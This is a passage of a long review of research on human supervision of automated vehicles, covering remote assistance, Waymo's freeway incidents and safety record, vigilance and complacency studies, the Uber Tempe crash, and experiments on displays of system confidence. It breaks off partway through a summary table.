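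In the 2024 study, Hickert and colleagues simulated a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties, using data from road sensors. In Los Angeles County, with a quarter of vehicles autonomous, the busiest moment required 32 supervisors, compared with 5,067 if each car had its own. Across all scenarios, remote supervision with cooperative cars cut the number needed by more than 99%, and sharing one team among the three counties reduced it further.

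These numbers cover only merging, on the assumption that the cars need no help with anything else. They leave out breaks and the time a supervisor needs between tasks. The 2024 study gives supervisors about five seconds' warning, but people in Lu's experiment chose wrongly in a quarter of dangerous scenes even after watching for nine seconds. The studies are good evidence that sharing supervisors saves labour, but they do not test whether someone could safely take over a merge remotely.

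### Choosing which vehicle needs attention

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for cars that may need help but are not in the queue because they have not asked for it. Each car sends a message containing nearby road markings, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the raw camera images.

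A language model in a data centre then writes a short explanation for the operator, which should help even if they have just switched from another car and know nothing about the scene. The model also scores the urgency of intervening from 0 to 10. A plan scores 0 if it is safe and efficient, 5 if safe but inefficient, and 10 if it poses an immediate danger.

The researchers trained the model on paths that people had driven and on worse alternatives, such as speeding up where the human driver had kept a steady speed. They report that its intervention failure rate was 19.9% lower than that of a general-purpose model given the scene as text. Their system took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough to reorder a queue but too slow for most emergencies.

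It could catch some bad plans that a car did not flag. It would be much less likely to catch a perception failure, because the message includes only objects the car has detected.

### When stopping is unsafe

The argument for remote advice depends on the car being able to stop safely while it waits. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency complained of robotaxis making unplanned stops in front of buses and trams.

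Sometimes many cars stop at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stalled in San Francisco's North Beach, blocking its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes more recent cases in San Francisco, where Waymo cars stalled or ran out of battery and needed towing, most notoriously on the Fourth of July.

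Events like these break the assumption that requests arrive independently. If a power cut made 600 cars ask for help at once, the 64 agents in the earlier example would need about five minutes to answer them all at 30 seconds each. If each car took five minutes, the last would wait about 45 minutes for an agent. Companies can prepare by moving cars off the road before a storm or keeping spare staff on call, but a ratio of cars to agents based on ordinary days is a poor guide to how they would cope.

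Tandon and colleagues drew on news reports and official records, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The cases show that stopping can protect the people in the car while putting others at risk. Choosing better places to stop is part of the solution, but a car may also need to recognise an ambulance crew's instructions or get help quickly enough to move out of the way.

### The freeway ban

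Most of Waymo's freeway failures in November 2026 were of the opposite kind: the cars kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out. Besides the three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame, California's motor vehicle department cited a car on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Paoletto reported that the car had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

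Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. It had stopped them in May after similar incidents and began gradually resuming them in late July. The cars were still carrying passengers on city streets as of November 18. California's restrictions will stay until Waymo shows its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

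These cases show the main weakness of waiting for the car to request help, which is that the car must first detect a closure early enough to avoid it or request advice. Waymo's software had repeatedly failed to do this, and the extra remote help that the company arranged in June was for cars already among the cones.

### Waymo's safety record

Despite these failures, Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians.

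An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million autonomous miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

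Software changes limit what the record shows, as they do with the mileage figures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this point to Sataua. Waymo also began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of its miles probably come from slower roads and provide less evidence about freeways.

Injury crash counts also leave out much of what worries regulators, such as the freeway incidents, in which nobody was hurt, and cars that delay ambulances without crashing. The record covers the cars and their remote staff together, so it can't show how much the staff contributed. It does show that a system in which nobody watches each car continuously can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, at least where Waymo has operated.

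### Proposed US rules

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office, which wants clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. But Zoox says California regulates how it trains its remote staff, and that an NHTSA exemption lets it use remote guidance if it meets conditions on training and reporting.

In July 2026, Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from California, proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes and holding up traffic at intersections. Pho reports that he announced them outside a San Francisco fire station with the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had welcomed Waymo onto the otherwise car-free Market Street the year before.

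## The view that people cannot be relied on to watch

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, was developing a motorway system that the driver would have to supervise. In 2013 it let people try the cars and filmed them. Some napped, put on make-up or played with their phones at up to 56 mph, as John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017. The company dropped the idea and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

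Sceptics of human monitoring think the company should have expected this, because people watch badly for rare failures even when they try hard.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge made the argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. This is some of the hardest work, and automation takes away the practice that prepared operators for it.

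Control skills fade without use, and Bainbridge warns that an expert who has only been monitoring may become a novice again. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. A takeover also usually means that something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has very little information to act on, much like Lu's participants after a few seconds of motorway video.

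If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, the person monitoring it cannot check its decisions as they happen. An alarm can take over some of the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators fill in a log was a traditional way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

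The most successful systems rarely need a person, so their operators get the least experience and may need the most training. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on skills that operators had learned by running plants manually and that later generations would lack. Carmakers, by contrast, sell Level 2 cars to people with no special training. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the argument to training, procedures and design, which they think can also worsen the problems engineers hope to solve with them.

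Bainbridge's argument doesn't fit cars perfectly. Many owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand on some trips, so they should stay in practice at steering. But a driver has only seconds to work out what is wrong, whereas a plant operator may have minutes.

### Why a better system may have a worse watcher

The car in the earlier example makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, so its driver might see about one a year. The driver of a car that makes a tenth as many might see one a decade, and will probably stop expecting any.

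Drivers can't easily tell from experience how often their car makes dangerous mistakes. The chance of driving 10,000 miles, or about a year, without one is 37% in a car that averages one every 10,000 miles, and 99% in a car that averages one every million. A year without a dangerous mistake is therefore only 2.7 times as likely in the far safer car, and someone who trusts the worse car after such a year has made an understandable error.

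A much better car can make up for a person watching it somewhat less well, so the sceptics need to show how much people's watching deteriorates, not just that it does.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and its maker, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's main cases were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

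The driver of a Level 2 car is in a similar position. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* notes that these systems could in theory free the driver's hands and feet, although the driver "supposedly" remains in command.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, made a related argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway does harm, Green argues, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. Green would require the agency to show first that the algorithm is suitable, and then that people can oversee it. The same requirement would make sense for a car whose approval depends on an attentive driver.

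Neither argument shows that people watch badly. Elish's concerns who pays when they do, and Green's relies on experiments that others have run.

### How attention fades

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators hunting for submarines missed more signals as their watch went on. He sat people in front of a blank clock face on which a pointer jumped forward once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it made a double jump, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three. Performance held up much better when people took half-hour breaks or heard after each signal whether they had caught it.

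Bainbridge cites Mackworth to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. "Cannot" seems too strong, since Mackworth's participants were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours. That is still far below the 99% in the earlier example of a driver correcting a car's mistakes. Mackworth's signals also came every two and a half minutes on average, while the driver of a good Level 2 car may wait months for a mistake to correct. However, a parked fire engine is much easier to notice than a double jump of the clock hand in Mackworth's test.

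Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in a driving simulator. For 40 minutes, participants sat in a car that drove itself and watched for vehicles stopped dangerously close to the road at junctions. They detected 30% fewer of these hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also found the job demanding and stressful. This suggests that watching wears people out rather than just boring them. If so, giving them extra tasks to keep them alert could make things worse.

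Ordinary drivers get tired too, so the fair comparison is with 40 minutes of manual driving. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, summarise another experiment by Greenlee's group that compared automated and manual driving in this way. Hazard detection did not differ significantly overall between the two, but it declined more steeply during automated driving.

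As time went on, the drivers using automation detected fewer hazards and gave more false alarms. They had become worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones, so d′ had fallen. If they had only learned how rare hazards are and begun to demand stronger evidence, which would be a sensible change in β, their false alarms would have decreased too. Lee and colleagues point out that participants only had to press a button, which is a poor substitute for braking or steering.

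### Complacency and the degree of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants did two flying tasks on a computer, tracking a target and managing fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes, and participants had to catch any that the automation missed. For some participants the automation always dealt with the same share of faults, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

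People caught about 82% of the automation's misses when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught failures efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend partly on having other tasks. This is mildly encouraging for Level 2 driving, where watching is supposed to be the only task, but a bored driver can easily start using a phone.

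A designer can't use the first result by making a car unreliable on purpose. Bainbridge had already advised against making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Even the better automation in the experiment missed one fault in eight, so its users had far more practice at catching failures than any driver should get.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had less of it to do. They also knew less about the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, as a car does constantly when it steers and brakes itself. More automation could still be worthwhile if failures are rare or mild enough.

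### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

These experiments all measure whether people notice a problem, but Victor, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) that noticing it may not be enough. They tested 106 Volvo employees on a track in Sweden. The most important results come from 76 of them, who each spent 30 minutes supervising a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish in the lane, and the test car did not brake or give a warning.

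The drivers knew they had to supervise. Sixteen had read detailed instructions and 60 had taken classroom training, which gave objects in the lane as an example of what the car might not handle. Anyone who looked away too much got a reminder. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went through the videos of these drivers moment by moment. The object first came into view 11 seconds before the car reached it, disappeared behind the vehicle ahead, and reappeared with about three seconds to go. These were the results by group:

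| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 |
| Bag in the lane | 46 | 13 |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Requiring people to hold the wheel did not clearly change the number of crashes or how soon people steered. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and about half never steered. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act.

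These drivers could see the obstacle clearly, so the problem was whether they expected the car to deal with it. Half an hour of faultless driving had led them to think it was unlikely to fail. Seeing the obstacle did little to change that expectation, because an obstacle looks the same whether or not the car is about to brake.

Drivers get better evidence when the car doesn't slow down, but that evidence comes late. At 70 km/h, a car braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 24 metres to stop, so it could wait until about 1.2 seconds before impact and still avoid a crash. Until then, a driver can't tell whether the car will brake late or has detected nothing. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that high-trust drivers let the object grow larger in their view before acting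 because they were waiting for the car to respond.

Inattention still played some part. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half-hour. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have affected their answers, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association only. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people do, and drivers on a test track would not expect a bag of rubbish to kill them. Even so, a camera that checked only where these drivers were looking would have classed nearly all of them as attentive in the last two seconds.

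### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
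|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Registers an emergency and starts a one-second delay | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
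| 0.02 s | Still travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with the emergency during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

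She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

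About five months before the crash, Uber's management had made the job harder by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one and having the remaining operator also record events on a tablet. The company had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. The crash is therefore better evidence of what happens when a company assumes that someone is watching than of what a well-supervised operator can do.

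The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But in the Volvo experiment, drivers had a clear view of the obstacle for about three seconds, and more than a quarter of them hit it while waiting for the car to act. An operator who was watching the road but trusted the car might have waited too.

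The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She chose to watch a television show at the wheel, so she is not a pure example of Elish's crumple zone. But Uber knew, or could have learned from its own cameras, that operators might stop watching the road.

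### Evidence that people can watch better

Most of the drivers on the Swedish track avoided the obstacle, including all 26 who had little trust that the car would cope. Evidently, people who expect a reliable car to fail can supervise it for half an hour and still step in. Instructions alone did not reliably produce that expectation, since everyone who crashed had received them.

Experience of failures may work better. In the 1993 study, people whose automation varied in reliability caught far more of its misses. Safety drivers also see their cars make mistakes, which ordinary owners seldom see, and those in Liang and colleagues' review took over in little more than a second on average. However, that average covers only completed takeovers, so it leaves out any failure the driver didn't notice.

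The evidence on holding the wheel is mixed. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored visual reminders then had to put their hands on the wheel, and coped better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Lee and colleagues cite another in which people reacted faster to failures without warning when their hands were on the wheel. Holding the wheel probably helps more when the car drifts than when it fails to brake, because the driver can feel the drift.

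Reminders also have a mixed record on real roads. In a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They soon learned to respond quickly to the first reminder, but they also learned how much they could do between reminders.

In a simulator experiment published in May 2026, Lee and colleagues tested 48 drivers on city streets by day and by night. When driving by hand, most acted before a potential hazard became a real one, for example while a pedestrian was still approaching the kerb. With a hands-off Level 2 system, they tended to wait until the danger was real, even though they knew the system could not respond to any hazard. Waiting was partly a reasonable way to follow the researchers' instruction to keep the automation on as much as possible, since half the potential hazards never became real. The result is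 therefore weaker evidence against human supervision than it first appears.

In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The participants looked consistently at the road when driving by hand, but when the automation was on they looked for long periods at the car's tablet, although they had no other task. The tablet showed upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Information meant to help people supervise the car can evidently also draw their eyes away from the road.

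The contrary evidence shows that supervision can improve, and it refutes the strongest version of this view, that effective watching is impossible. But it doesn't show that ordinary owners can correct 99% of a car's mistakes after months without any.

### What the sceptics would do instead

One alternative is to swap the roles: the person drives and the machine guards against the person's mistakes. Automatic emergency braking is a simple version. Toyota has worked on a more ambitious one, called Guardian, which blends the driver's steering and braking with its own when a crash seems likely. Software doesn't get bored, and a person who is driving stays in practice and knows what is happening on the road. Guarding is also easier to automate than driving, because the driver can handle unusual situations, such as an odd arrangement of cones.

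The car in Tempe came with such a system from the factory. Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and the car's automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

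A guardian that brakes hard for a false alarm can cause a crash, so designers delay its braking until a collision is nearly certain, which may be too late to prevent one. Drivers may also rely on the guardian and look at their phones. *Adaptive automation* describes a simulator test of a car that takes control by itself when the driver looks away. Each drive lasted less than six minutes, with no other traffic and no emergencies, and participants got a better score for doing well at a distracting task. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would look away more often on a real road once they knew that the car would take control. A guardian also doesn't give drivers the rest that many want from automation.

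The other alternative is to wait until the car needs no watcher. Bainbridge wrote that if a failure is too fast for a person to handle, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Victor and colleagues would also accept a car that makes it unmistakable to drivers that it is only assisting them and that they must lead.

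Delay may also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 that introducing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would probably save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Sceptics of human monitoring can accept this argument, because a car can be far from perfect and still not need constant watching, as Waymo's record suggests.

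Testing is a bigger difficulty for the sceptics, because a developer usually has to test its car on public roads with someone watching before it can show that the car needs no watcher. Uber's operator in Tempe had this job. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. A company can do this for a few hundred employees on known routes, but doing so for the millions of people who buy a Level 2 car would be much harder.

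## Does it help to show how confident the system is?

In the Volvo experiment, 21 drivers hit an obstacle they could plainly see, and nearly all had expected the car to deal with it. Designers of confidence displays want to correct that kind of expectation. If a screen had shown the car's confidence falling as the obstacle came into view, some of those drivers might have steered without waiting to see whether the car would brake.

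Supporters think a live display of the car's confidence would let people watch a film while confidence was high and look up when it fell. They also expect it to keep people's trust in line with the car's real ability, which changes with the weather and the road. Critics expect the display to draw people's eyes away from the road, alarm them for no reason, or reassure them just before the car fails. Almost all the evidence comes from driving simulators, where researchers stage the failures.

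### Early results with faces and bars

Two experiments from 2013 were the first to suggest that showing the system's confidence helps in driving. One, *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), showed some participants a symbol of an uncertain face whenever the situation was unclear. Participants did other tasks while the car drove, and had to cooperate with the automation to stay safe. When the automation failed, those who had seen the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed speed or direction. They also knew more about the car's fallibility, yet trusted and accepted it more.

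Helldin and colleagues used seven bars instead of a face. According to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers who saw the bars could spend longer looking away from the road than drivers who didn't, and still took over faster. Supporters of confidence displays hope for both effects.

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) notes that people in this experiment, by contrast, trusted the car less with the bars, and that Helldin's group considered this lower trust better matched to what the car could do. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because whether trust should rise or fall depends on how good the car is and how much people trusted it to begin with. A trust rating alone therefore can't show whether a display works.

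### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues tested a display with more levels and measured more of its effects. Thirty-four people searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. Fog came and went. One group had a display in the instrument panel that showed an animated heartbeat and its rate, and the other group did not. The rate ranged from 50 beats a minute when visibility was above a kilometre to 140 when it fell below about 90 metres. The panel also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up.

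Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle while another was passing on the right. The car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would have hit the stopped vehicle.

| Average after the request | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

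The first two differences are fairly large, at 0.77 and 0.96 standard deviations. The third could easily be due to chance. The estimates are imprecise because so few people took part. The extra time to collision, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.1 seconds.

The heartbeat seems to have helped by preparing people before the request. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before it, people with the display spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the earlier clear stretch, and about 22 points less looking at the tablet. The group without the display hardly changed where it looked. When the researchers froze the simulation partway through and asked about the surrounding traffic, the heartbeat group got more answers right. Its trust in the car also fell as the fog thickened, while the other group's trust stayed much the same, even though people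 in both groups could see the fog if they looked up.

The heartbeat display demanded attention and effort, as the critics had predicted. Just before the request, people spent 12% of their time looking at it. They completed fewer searches on the tablet than the other group, even when the heartbeat was at its slowest, and rated the drive as more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who monitored such a display for a long time began to miss changes, and they doubt that owners would keep checking if the car kept driving safely.

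The heartbeat depended only on visibility, so a driver who knew that fog makes the car less reliable could have learned just as much by looking through the windscreen. The experiment shows that a live reminder works better than none, but a standing notice about fog, with a chime when the fog arrived, might have worked as well and required fewer glances.

### Falling bars against a single request

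A Level 3 car will issue takeover requests anyway, so it is more useful for a designer to know whether a confidence display adds anything to them. Hopkins (2019) compared the two in *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto. The 36 participants, aged 25 to 30, had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. They followed another car in a simulator with both systems on while doing a task on a tablet.

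Seventeen people had a display of seven bars, based on Helldin's, in the lower corner of the front screen. The other 19 got a takeover request, consisting of an icon and a loud beep, 6 seconds before each failure. Everyone also did two drives without the display or the request. In some drives the failures were predictable, because the lane keeping followed the edge of the road into a turning lane at a junction, a weakness Hopkins had explained beforehand. In others, nothing on the road indicated that a failure was coming.

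People with the bars took control 1.8 seconds sooner than people with the request at predictable failures (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.4 seconds) and 2.2 seconds sooner at unpredictable ones (0.5 to 3.8 seconds). At predictable failures they also steered more smoothly, turning the wheel through a range about 8 degrees smaller.

Hopkins points out that this was not a fair comparison. The display dropped to five bars 26 seconds before a failure, then to four and three, and finally to two at 6 seconds, when it turned orange and the same beep sounded. A failure followed every drop. People with the bars therefore got the other group's alarm plus 20 seconds' extra notice, but gained only about 2 seconds from it. This is good evidence that early warning helps, but much weaker evidence about a live confidence reading, which would often fall and recover without any failure.

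### A coloured bar beside a film

The largest of these experiments provides the least evidence for using a display on its own. Gerber and colleagues showed 215 people a 14-minute film of a drive through an Australian city, with an entertaining video projected in front of them as if on the windscreen. They told participants to stay ready to drive, to press a button whenever they noticed certain roadside signs, and to pay attention to the video because they would be quizzed on it afterwards.

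One group saw only the video. A second also saw wing-shaped bars beside it that grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the video when uncertainty was high, though the sound continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions. The eye-tracking data were usable for 209 people.

| Group | Average time looking at the video | Part of that time when uncertainty was not high |
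|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not reduce the time people spent looking at the video. The average was 39 seconds higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. Interruptions cut the time by 97 seconds (about 0.55 standard deviations), and bars and interruptions together cut it by 119 seconds (about 0.73 standard deviations).

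About four-fifths of each reduction came while the video was playing normally. People whose video had been interrupted kept glancing at the road afterwards, in a rhythm that Gerber and colleagues call "echoes". The researchers suspect that the bars alone left people to decide whether to stop watching, which is hard for someone absorbed in a story. The bars became a warning that the video was about to stop when they were combined with interruptions. People who had both bars and interruptions seemed to look up sooner than those who had only interruptions, but their total viewing times did not differ significantly.

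Near the end of the drive, when a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road without looking, the group with only the bars appeared to shift its gaze late. This is suggestive, but the researchers judged it by watching maps of where each group looked, and nobody had to take over. They also could not tell whether someone was looking at the semi-transparent video or through it at the road. The four groups noticed the roadside signs about equally well, so the extra glances may not have made people much more aware of their surroundings.

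Interrupting the video had surprisingly few drawbacks. The groups gave the system almost identical ratings for ease of use and remembered about as much of the video. Fourteen minutes in a laboratory may not show how a car's owner would feel after a month of interruptions, particularly one who had paid extra to watch films. Even so, the result suggests that it might be better for a car to use its confidence to decide when to pause the entertainment than to display that confidence and rely on the driver to act on it.

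### The car's confidence or the hazard on the road

*Towards trustworthy automation* (Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared showing drivers the car's confidence ("internal awareness") with showing them what the car had found on the road ("external awareness"). According to the abstract, expressing uncertainty had an "adverse effect on driver experience and performance", while showing the external problem improved both. This is the strongest published result against confidence displays among the experiments here.

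Ten people each tried five displays in a moving simulator, with six handovers per display. Before each handover, the car drove itself for three to five minutes while they watched videos on a tablet, then gave a 5-second countdown with beeps. Some handovers happened for no visible reason, such as at the end of a mapped route. Others involved a stationary obstacle, such as roadworks, or a moving one, such as a swerving car. In these cases, the driver took control two seconds away from the obstacle.

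The researchers ranked the displays from best to worst:

| Rank | What the display added to the countdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | An icon showing the type of hazard and where it was |
| 2 | A general hazard icon showing roughly where the problem was |
| 3 | The specific hazard icon and a face showing the car's confidence |
| 4 | The face alone, which could smile, look neutral or frown |
| 5 | Nothing |

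This ranking doesn't fit the abstract well. The face alone came fourth but still beat the basic display, so overall it seems to have helped slightly rather than done harm. It did worst with moving hazards, where people used the brake and accelerator more than with any other display. The researchers counted heavier braking as a sign of a poor takeover, but it may have been a sensible response to a swerving car. They also report that the car's uncertainty made people uneasy.

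A frown meant that the car could not cope and had to hand over, but the beeps and the countdown already showed this, so the frown added almost no new information. A specific hazard icon, such as one for roadworks on the left, was more useful because it showed the driver where to look, and drivers found the problem fastest with it. Some drivers also noticed the large general icon out of the corner of their eye before the beep, which gave them a little more time.

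People also watched the videos most with the three displays that had hazard icons, which Rezvani and colleagues attribute to greater trust. Across the five displays, average trust rose almost exactly in step with how aware of its surroundings people thought the car was. The trust was justified in this experiment because the car announced every hazard. On a real road, a driver who relaxed because the car usually marks hazards would be poorly prepared to respond when it failed to detect one.

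The experiment had only ten participants and no significance tests for the ranking, so the order of neighbouring displays could easily change in a repeat. The fall from first to third place when the face was added to the specific icon might be due to clutter, as the researchers think, or to chance. The experiment gives reasonable support for telling drivers what the problem is, but much weaker support for the claim that showing confidence does harm. Beller and colleagues got better results with a face.

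### Vibration and augmented reality

A screen display can work only if someone looks at it. Driessen (2019), in *Feeling Uncertain*, tried a belt with 16 small motors instead. The belt vibrated on the side another vehicle was approaching from, starting 9 seconds before a possible collision and growing stronger as the time ran out. If the sensors could not determine the vehicle's lane, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions.

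Drivers did better with the sweeping signal than with a belt that stayed still until the sensor readings were certain. In poor visibility, they accepted it about as readily as a precise signal. They were driving the car themselves, so the experiment does not show how the belt would affect someone supervising automation. But the belt combined what Rezvani and colleagues had tested separately, because it showed uncertainty about the position of a particular vehicle. That is probably easier to act on than a general reading, since the driver knows at once which part of the road to check.

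Augmented reality would place the information over the driver's view of the road. In Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), people sorted possible graphics from low to high uncertainty and were most consistent when ordering changes in colour and animation. This shows which graphics people can read, but not whether the graphics would hide a hazard or help anyone take over.

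### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways for a single explanation to account for their results. Another experiment shows how people read a finely graded display. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, put a strip of lights above a tablet on which 20 people did mental arithmetic and memorised letters. The strip changed shade every second, on a scale from red for low reliability to green for high, while the car overtook slower vehicles and sometimes made mistakes.

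| Experiment | What set the reading | Where people saw or felt it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunze and colleagues | Visibility in fog | Instrument panel | No display |
| Hopkins | Time left before a staged failure | Corner of the front screen | Request 6 s before failure |
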